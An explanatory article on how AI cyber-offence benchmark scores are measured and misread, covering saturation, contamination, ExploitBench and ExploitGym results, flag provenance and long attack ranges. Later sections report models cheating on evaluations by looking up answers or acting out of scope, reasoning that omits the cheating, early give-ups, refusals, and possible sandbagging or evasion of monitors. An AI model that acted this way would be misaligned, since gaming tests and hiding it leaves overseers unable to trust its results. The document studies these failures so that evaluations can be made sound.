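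Anthropic also found that its grader had rejected some correct submissions, so it corrected its older scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had been known for scoring 100% with 30 tries per task. Its corrected score on single attempts was also 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Other corrections, to the public Cybench record, have lowered some older models' scores because of contamination.

Scores have risen most steeply on OpenAI's CTF tasks. OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each task 16 times and reports pass@12, which can make a modest gain in reliability look large. If all the tasks were equally hard, a score of 27% would mean that about 2.6% of single attempts succeeded, and 76% would mean about 11%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. The 76% score doesn't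 show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could reliably solve three-quarters of the tasks.

The 73% for AISI's expert-level tasks is an average over single attempts, so it describes what a typical attempt achieves. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its practitioner and expert tasks but only 2.5 million on the two easier levels. Because these limits differ, a reader can't use the results to work out how quickly success falls as tasks get harder.

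The CyberGym paper reported in 2025 that the best combinations of model and scaffold reproduced about 20% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic measured 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Anthropic soon revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine.

### How a nearly full benchmark hides a gap

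A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Near the maximum, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in scores. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are four times another's. On a set where the weaker model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1 and the stronger model's are 4 to 1, so they score 50% and 80%. On an easier set where the weaker model solves 98%, its odds are 49 to 1 and the stronger model's are 196 to 1, so they score 98% and 99.5%. If the easier set has 40 tasks, that gap is less than one task.

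In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of security benchmarks, and sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's capabilities. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and not from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturated. When two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both.

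A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score, though it suspects the true maximum is lower. CyberGym's instructions also don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that the best models can crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw is accepted. A model that scores 83% may therefore have failed some tasks because it misunderstood which flaw counted.

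### Epoch AI's combined index

Because Epoch AI's cyber index combines many benchmarks, no single saturated test decides the comparison. The index is an adaptation of the group's general capabilities index, which gives every model one ability value, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, except that the benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the models' scores rather than human timings. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. On a saturated benchmark, the best models are on the flat top of the curve, where even a large increase in C hardly changes the expected score, so the benchmark contributes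 little to ranking them.

The formula assumes that a strong enough model could score 100%. Where that is impossible, Epoch AI rescales the results. ExploitGym's builders told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of their 898 flaws can be exploited, so it set the ceiling at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes then give it a score of 27% instead of 17%. Epoch AI says that any ceiling of 50% or more would give much the same index.

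Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend is seven months, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5's lead is smaller, with an interval of one to five months. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is therefore good, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Some of the inputs are also rough, because Epoch AI had to read several scores off published charts and combined single-attempt scores with others that allow eight, 12 or 16 attempts. The index also includes AISI's cyber ranges and a Microsoft test of defensive work, so it covers more than narrow offensive tasks.

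Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well models build exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so the index provides much less information about that ability.

### Harder tasks: ExploitBench and ExploitGym

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had instead asked the model to look for unknown flaws in real software and build exploits for them. This showed what the model could do but gave no precise measurement for comparing it with other models.

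Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that earlier benchmarks count a crash as a successful exploit, although the hardest work comes after the crash. They divide progress on each of their 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 milestones arranged in five tiers:

1. The agent's input reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program.
3. The agent gains some control over memory, but only inside a protective barrier within V8.
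4. It gains control over memory outside that barrier.
5. It takes over the program and can run any code it likes.

The agent receives the developers' fix and has 300 turns. V8's normal protections stay on. A program checks every milestone, using fresh random values where a model might otherwise fake or hard-code an answer. Google pays people for similar work, offering $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use.

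All eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code, and crashes were common. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ever ran code of its choice, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own scaffold. A test that recorded only whether a model did this would have shown almost nothing for the public models. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws with the standard scaffold. On the public leaderboard, which The Decoder reported on in May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 milestones when the scaffold gave it occasional prompts, compared with 5.51 for GPT-5.5.

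*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software but gives no partial credit. It contains 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that can read a hidden flag. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The standard protections were off in the main test. The researchers then switched them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

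| Model | Exploits with protections off (of 898) | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with protections off, and 2.1 times as many with them on. Turning on the protections made the test harder and separated the two leading models more clearly, without adding any tasks. Mythos Preview did not lead on every type of target, however. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, and it solved 26 tasks that no other model did.

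A model can also score low because it gives up early or refuses tasks. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. According to the logs, it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The two-hour limit also lowered the score of the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which kept adding successes in runs of up to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had levelled off within 30 minutes.

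Making a test harder depends on predicting what models will find hard, and specialists don't always predict this correctly. Irregular sorted its FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Elite, where both scored zero, was the only tier clearly harder than the one below it for both models. The average score across all the challenges can still show that Astra is stronger, but the tier labels are a poor guide to how strong it is.

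### The newest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, compares several models on the harder benchmarks:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not given | 30.4% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 28.4% | not given |
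| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | not given |

OpenAI's table lists the two Mythos scores under the name Fable, which Anthropic uses for the same models with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 confirms that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

These ExploitGym scores aren't comparable with the ones from May because OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and no internet access, and tested its own models without a time limit. Astra's 42.4% leaves room for improvement, but less than it seems to. If about 65% of the tasks in the revised version are solvable, Astra has already solved nearly two-thirds of the solvable ones.

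Published results on these benchmarks are fewer and older for Gemini and for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.1 have only their low ExploitGym scores from May, and Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July. OpenAI's table includes Gemini 3.8 Flash but gives no security scores for it. How far these models trail the leaders depends heavily on the benchmark. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash came within eight points of GPT-5.5, whereas on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 30 times as many tasks as GLM-5.1. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5.1 may differ in ability, but a reader who looked only at Cybench could easily conclude that Chinese developers had almost caught up.

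### Renewing the tasks

Less than four months after ExploitBench was published, GPT-6 Astra got a full score on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also rates the model's cyber capability Critical, reports 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw, exploited that one and got full credit.

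To get a cleaner measurement, OpenAI built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The drop from 100% has at least three possible explanations.

Astra's training data can't have included descriptions of the new flaws, whereas the older ones had been public long enough for people to publish write-ups and, in some cases, working exploits.

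The new set's tasks are harder because they require exploits that work in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8. OpenAI adds that some of the flaws may not allow an agent to run its own code, so a perfect score may be impossible.

On the original set, OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. The new score must be calculated differently, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, and a count of exploited flaws would be a whole number. It is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts at every flaw, the old scoring would give it about 92%, and most of the drop would disappear. If it always succeeded on eight flaws and never on the other twelve, the old scoring would give it 40%, and the drop would barely shrink.

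The published scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed. To separate them, a tester would need to compare results on old and new flaws of similar difficulty, using the same environment and scoring method.

Comparing models on the new set is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the 300-turn limit. Astra scored more than three times the higher figure on flaws it had not seen in training. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which memorised exploits can't explain.

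There is similar evidence for Mythos Preview. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, points out that the model exploited one ExploitBench flaw for which no public exploit exists. Lee describes another success in which the model used a method that he and a human expert had privately discussed and rejected as too complex. Cheng and colleagues identify the flaw, which is the one Astra failed to exploit before it fell back on its memory of another. A full score on old flaws can therefore reflect both recall and real skill, in proportions that may vary by task and model.

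New tasks can still be too easy for current models. Cheng and colleagues also updated SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). They used 12 cases reported after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, so the new set could not measure any further skill it might have at finding exploits. OpenAI's newly adopted SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on 262 files made from 19 privately developed programs, also leaves little room to measure improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the files within four attempts.

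Developers can also renew a benchmark by removing tasks that have become too easy. Anthropic did this with a test based on flaws in Firefox 147, in which a model starts from one of 50 groups of crashes and looks for a flaw it can exploit. Mythos Preview nearly always used the same two flaws, wherever it started, so the test mostly measured how well it could exploit those two. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score unexpectedly rose. Based on a few logs, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising without being able to exploit them, and did better once it had to look elsewhere.

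Developers eventually stop reporting scores on a saturated benchmark. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its CTF tasks and CVE-Bench, and Anthropic's list of capability tests no longer included Cybench or CyberGym. This saves money, but it also ends the record of scores, so a later model that did worse on the old tasks would go unnoticed. AISI has found that newer models often do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

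### What a full score still shows

Mythos Preview made 350 attempts at 35 Cybench tasks without a failure. If the attempts were independent, its average failure rate on those tasks is very unlikely to be above 1%. This is strong evidence that the model is reliable on tasks of this kind, and it rules out any argument that the model is safe because it can't do them.

A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still be useful for testing weaker ones. If an open-weight model reaches 100% on Cybench, anyone can download that level of skill, and its developer can no longer withdraw it. Testers can also still compare how efficiently models solve the tasks after success rates level off. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that would be visible even if both had solved every task.

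When two models both get full scores on a benchmark, their scores can't show which is better or how well either would do on harder tasks. Scores that stay at 100% also don't mean that progress has slowed. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Cybench when it exploited only 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym. Within five months, another model had more than doubled that percentage on a revised version of ExploitGym.

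## Does a captured flag show that the model has the skill?

A captured flag proves only that the model obtained the right string, although most readers of a score will assume that the model found and exploited the flaw. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A single task has low construct validity if models can capture its flag without the skill, or if models with the skill often fail for unrelated reasons.

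### Where a correct flag can come from

A model can end up with the right flag in several ways:

- It finds the flaw and exploits it, as the designer intended.
- It recalls the answer because the task or a published solution was in its training data, which is known as contamination.
- It looks up a published solution during the attempt.
- It guesses.
- It takes a shortcut that the designer overlooked, for instance because the task exposes its flag by accident.

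CAISI advises evaluators to make sure that tasks and scoring measure what they are meant to measure and are difficult to game. It considers this especially hard with agents, because a model that can run code or use the internet has many more unintended ways to reach an answer.

Some of these routes make a score more misleading than others. If the model looked up the solution, the captured flag doesn't show how it would do against a target that nobody has written about. But an unplanned route that still requires breaking into the target may take as much skill as the planned one. The tester therefore has to decide before the test which routes count, and find out afterwards which one the model took.

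### Tracing flags to their source

In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduced CTF-ABACUS, a method for working out from the log of an attempt how the agent got the flag. The researchers tested six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode's CTF set, a set from the training company Hack The Box, and the small collection CTFTiny. Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2) and three were American (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8). The models made 1,435 attempts in total, using the D-CIPHER scaffold with a limit of $3 per attempt.

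The method has four steps:

1. It puts the agent's actions in order and pairs each with the output that followed.
2. A language model acting as a judge labels each action with a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a technique.
3. The method records where the flag first appeared, which may be the target's output, an outside source or only the agent's own reasoning.
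4. The judge decides when, if ever, the agent first exploited the target. If the target revealed the flag after that point, an executed attack supports the success.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every attempt separately, and people settled all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. The main results use Claude's judgements. After excluding 47 attempts that they couldn't evaluate, the researchers had 1,056 captured flags:

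| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the target, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked by the set-up or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Accidental exposure was about nine times as common as recall and lookup together. Better task design would therefore have removed much more of the problem in this study than keeping tasks secret. Across the four benchmarks, the share of flags backed by an executed attack ranged from 62% (Cybench) to 87%.

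When the researchers counted only flags captured with an executed attack, every model's score fell, by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because the 286 excluded flags are 27% of all captured flags, which is above that range, but come from about 20% of the attempts, which is within it.

The correction also changed the models' order. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60 for the pooled benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. On individual benchmarks it ranged from −0.06 for Hack The Box to 0.88 for Cybench. The drops in overall score differed by at most 5.2 points between models, so only models that started within about five points of each other can have changed places overall. A lead of two or three points on these benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another, though a ten-point lead would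 have survived the correction.

The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. Which model was used explained no more of the variation between attempts than would be expected by chance. The researchers therefore treat the correction as a property of each benchmark rather than a penalty for particular models.

Removing a few bad tasks would not be enough to fix the benchmarks. On 40% of the 196 challenges where models captured at least one flag, some successes were supported by an executed attack and others were not, so the same task was a valid test for one model but not for another. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. Searching the logs with a keyword filter doesn't help either, because the filter marked 29.0% of the unsupported successes and 28.2% of those with an executed attack.

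CTF-ABACUS has no reference solutions, so the judges have to infer when an exploit took place. Security researchers who re-judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of those labelled as genuine and 86.7% of those labelled as showing no attack. If these rates hold throughout and every disagreement is a mistake by the judge, about 50 successes would no longer count as having an executed attack and about 20 others would. The share of successes with an executed attack would then fall from 73% to 70%. Errors of this size wouldn't change the main finding, although on very easy tasks even people can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

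The strict count also excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, even though a model that solves a cryptography problem without running an attack has still shown skill in cryptography. Including these flags raises the supported share to 84%.

Faults in the set-up may explain some of the remaining unsupported flags. In the two such attempts that the researchers describe in detail, one on Cybench and one on InterCode's set, the agent could not reach what it was supposed to attack or analyse and fell back on a published or remembered answer. The median model in their tests captured only 36% of the Cybench flags, whereas Kassianik and colleagues had recorded success rates of 94% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 with a lower spending limit. The scaffolds differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some targets weren't working. Cybench's poor result here may therefore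 be due more to this installation than to the benchmark itself.

### Fresh tasks and rewritten tasks

If contamination inflates scores, models should do worse on unpublished tasks. *CTFusion* tests this by entering agents in live competitions, where no solutions are public yet. The agents share one team account, and the software forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they barely affect the human players' rankings.

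In one study, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each ran with two scaffolds and had three attempts per task. The average success rate was 14.4% on 180 old tasks from NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in five competitions held in 2025. Each model's success rate was more than twice as high on the old tasks, and the models ranked in the same order on both sets.

Contamination is only one possible reason for the difference, since the live tasks may have been harder. The two sets were roughly comparable by the weights that the website CTFtime gives competitions, but the researchers consider those weights a coarse guide and call their evidence suggestive. When they told two of the models to use only their own reasoning and nothing remembered about the task, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This experiment adds little, because a difference that small could be due to chance and a model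 can't forget something on request. Scores also fell on OpenAI's fresh set of V8 flaws for ExploitBench, and the reason is similarly uncertain.

The evidence that agents look up answers is much clearer. With a web search tool, D-CIPHER's success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 successes out of 540. The logs contained 71 cases of agents looking for published answers or solutions, enough to account for the whole gain. Human players also search the web, but a live competition is still a fair test of skill because the answers aren't online yet. On an old task with web search, the success rate partly measures how well the agent finds published answers.

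Another way to check for memorised answers is to rewrite a task while keeping its underlying flaw the same. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 challenges written in Python, 14 from InterCode and two from Cybench. Their software produced 23 variants of each without changing what the program does, and used a known solution to check that every variant was still solvable. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per variant.

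| Version of the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names in the code changed | 97.3% |
| One kind of irrelevant code or comment added | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| Several kinds added together | 64.0% |
| Several kinds added and names changed | 55.7% |
| Code heavily obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Changing all the names in the code hardly hurt the models, so they were probably not relying on recognising familiar code. Heavy obfuscation did hurt them. It should have had little effect if they had remembered the flags, because they could have submitted a flag without reading the program. This suggests that the models were mostly solving these tasks themselves, at least when the code was readable.

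The drops in success rate lower in the table are harder to interpret. In 97.9% of failed attempts, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% failed because of a wrong flag. The models may have been able to solve many of the rewritten tasks with a higher limit, since AISI allows more than twelve times as many tokens even on its narrow suite. So the success rates show how much extra effort the rewriting required, but they don't establish that the models lacked the skill.

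Honarvar and colleagues also deliberately chose easy tasks that models could already solve, because they would learn nothing from making an unsolved task harder. Three of the 16 required only running the supplied program, and models solved those almost every time, however much the code had changed. Without those three, the success rate on obfuscated code would have been about 12% instead of 28%. Harder tasks might be more vulnerable to memorisation, because a model that can't work out an answer gains more from remembering it.

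### When models break the rules

Some unintended successes come from actions that the task forbids. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating means taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used a language model to review 475 runs of its cyber tests for each of five models. All five attempted to cheat in some runs, at rates listed in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

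| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates showed no clear trend with model capability, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases.

The rates of detected cheating include attempts whether or not they succeeded, so they can't be subtracted from a model's score. Even if every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had captured a flag it could not have captured honestly, its success rate would have been too high by at most 14 percentage points. AISI says it knows of no such error in its published scores, because staff read the transcripts by hand to check for it. This review is a strong safeguard against cheating that staff can recognise, but they may have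 overlooked some, and AISI expects detection to become harder as models improve.

Reading the transcript is a more reliable way to identify cheating than asking the model. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases.

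Reading every transcript is slow, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. In its own review of Cybench runs, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task with an online answer, one where o3 had, and none for the other models. These four cases are roughly 0.3% of logs. At that rate, a random sample of 100 logs has about a three in four chance of containing no cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating than earlier audits of the same benchmark, Cybench. Each of 22 models attempted 23 tasks once, with web access and search tools but no instruction against cheating. Of the 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. The models captured the flag in 41.5% of all runs, but the figure falls to 26.1% if those 78 are not counted as successes. Much of the difference from earlier audits comes from this set-up and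 from counting a run as cheating if it contained any forbidden attempt, whether or not that attempt produced the flag.

The researchers then repeated the test with a plain instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, and again with a stern one that threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with the plain instruction and to 8.5% with the stern one. A cheating rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

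*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. AISI's July rates may therefore be too high for the models of late 2026.

### How should a tester score a tainted success?

Counting a tainted success as a success gives the model credit for work it may not have done. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues shows that this is often wrong:

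| Model | Flags captured with no instruction (of 23) | In clean runs | Clean runs after the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten successes were clean. But when they told it not to cheat, it captured nine flags cleanly, so the original score, though inflated, was a fairly good estimate of what the model could do.

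The same pattern holds across all 22 models. Between the test with no instruction and the one with the stern instruction, tainted successes fell by 67 and clean ones rose by 42. Models could probably have solved more than half of those tasks without cheating, although individual rows are noisy because each model had only one attempt per task. Rerunning the test with clearer rules is a better way to find out whether a model has the skill than any method of scoring the tainted runs.

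When a tester can't do that, the choice of scoring rule may decide the result. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
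|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so little data constrains the upper end of the curve. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

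AISI cites this evaluation as an example of how cheating can invalidate a result. Its tasks were not security tasks, but a cyber time horizon would be vulnerable to the same problem because it also depends on the few longest tasks in the suite.

METR also cautions against taking a lower cheating rate as proof of better behaviour. If future models show much less cheating, they may be behaving better or they may have learned to evade detection, and an outside test before release can't determine which.

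### When a failure misleads

A model can also fail a task even though it has the skill. Audits that examine only successful runs will never catch this.

Refusals are the easiest cause of low scores to spot. They caused GPT-5.6 Sol's very low first score on Cybench. Developers can help by giving testers a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

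A model may also stop without openly refusing. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages when given the plain instruction not to cheat, and in 13 it never used a tool. The researchers excluded the whole set of runs. The model captured five and four flags under the other two conditions, so a score of zero would have measured its reaction to one paragraph of instructions rather than its skill.

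Broken tasks lower every model's score at once, which makes them harder to notice. CTFusion found that 26 of the NYU tasks needed repair, for reasons such as missing files, and it rebuilt those it could and dropped the rest. An impossible task can also provoke cheating. AISI's most striking case occurred on a task that no model could solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model's efforts were extreme enough to set off a security alert. A broken task can therefore produce a false success as well as a false failure, as the two CTF-ABACUS cases with unreachable targets also show.

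Small token budgets also cause misleading failures. Reading the logs of failed attempts helps separate these causes, and the partial-credit method of Al-Kaswan and colleagues can show whether an agent stalled near the end or never got started. If the agent never connected to its target, the set-up was probably faulty. If it was still making progress when its tokens ran out, it should be retested with a larger budget.

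Deliberate underperformance would be harder to detect, because a model that was holding back could make mistakes that look ordinary. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) takes this possibility more seriously than Goemans and colleagues did in 2024, warning that capable models may limit their performance in evaluations. It also says METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. A model would normally need to recognise tests to hold back only during them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, which is evidence of that ability but not of deliberate underperformance.

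These errors matter most for the inability argument. A developer who relies on it needs to check failed runs at least as carefully as successful ones.

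## Do narrow scores predict success in longer attacks?

Even if every captured flag behind a score is genuine, the score measures performance on separate tasks, whereas a real attack links many tasks together. The simplest way to estimate the success rate for a whole attack is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the result is about 72%.

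By this arithmetic, small differences between high scores on single steps lead to large differences in how often a model finishes an attack. A model needs to complete about 96.3% of single steps to finish 30% of its attacks, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A tester would need roughly 900 attempts per model for a good chance of telling the two single-step rates apart, but a suite of 70 tasks with five attempts at each provides only 350. Two models could therefore look equal on a narrow benchmark even though one is twice as likely to finish a long attack.

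### Why the steps don't simply multiply

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats the first failed step as the end of the attack. An agent can usually read the error and try again. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Without retries, it would finish a 32-step attack less than once in a thousand attempts. With up to three tries at each step, it would get past each step 99.2% of the time and finish the attack 77% of the time.

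Retries don't help an agent that has no chance of completing a step because it lacks the skill, and an average score can hide this weakness. For example, two agents could both average 97.5% across the 32 steps. If the first has a 97.5% chance at every step, it finishes 44% of its attacks. If the second always succeeds at 31 steps but succeeds at the other one only 20% of the time, it finishes 20%.

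The calculation is also too optimistic because the tester chooses the objective in a narrow task, while the agent has to choose its own next step in a long attack. If the agent in the first example also chose the right next step only 90% of the time and could not recover from a wrong choice, it would finish fewer than 1% of its attacks instead of 19%. Retries and wrong turns also use up a token budget that all the steps share. AISI allows 100 million tokens for its 32-step range, or about 3 million per step, which is only slightly more than the 2.5 million it allows for a single task when it tracks models on its narrow suite.

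Nobody can tell from single-task scores which of these errors is larger. Testers have to run the longer attack and compare.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones (McFadyen et al.), so AISI can also measure how far an unsuccessful attempt got.

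In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three full attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step and unable to recover from a failure, a 30% completion rate would imply that failed attempts averaged only 12 steps. They got further either because the model recovered from early mistakes or because the later steps were harder, and ten attempts are too few to tell which.

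AISI tested GPT-5.5 the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists average success rates on expert-level narrow tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so that model's two scores differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps in the range. It finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in its May update.

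The narrow scores thus correctly placed these two models level with each other and ahead of GPT-5.4, but poorly predicted how often either would finish. Solving about 70% of expert-level tasks gave no good reason to expect a 30% completion rate in the range rather than 5% or 60%.

AISI then received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved after further training, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This is only weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time.

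AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. By the multiplication rule, a model that finishes 32 steps 30% of the time should finish seven steps 77% of the time. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 finished Cooling Tower. AISI reports that the later checkpoint was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The same calculation, based on that checkpoint's results on The Last Ones, predicts a success rate of 89%.

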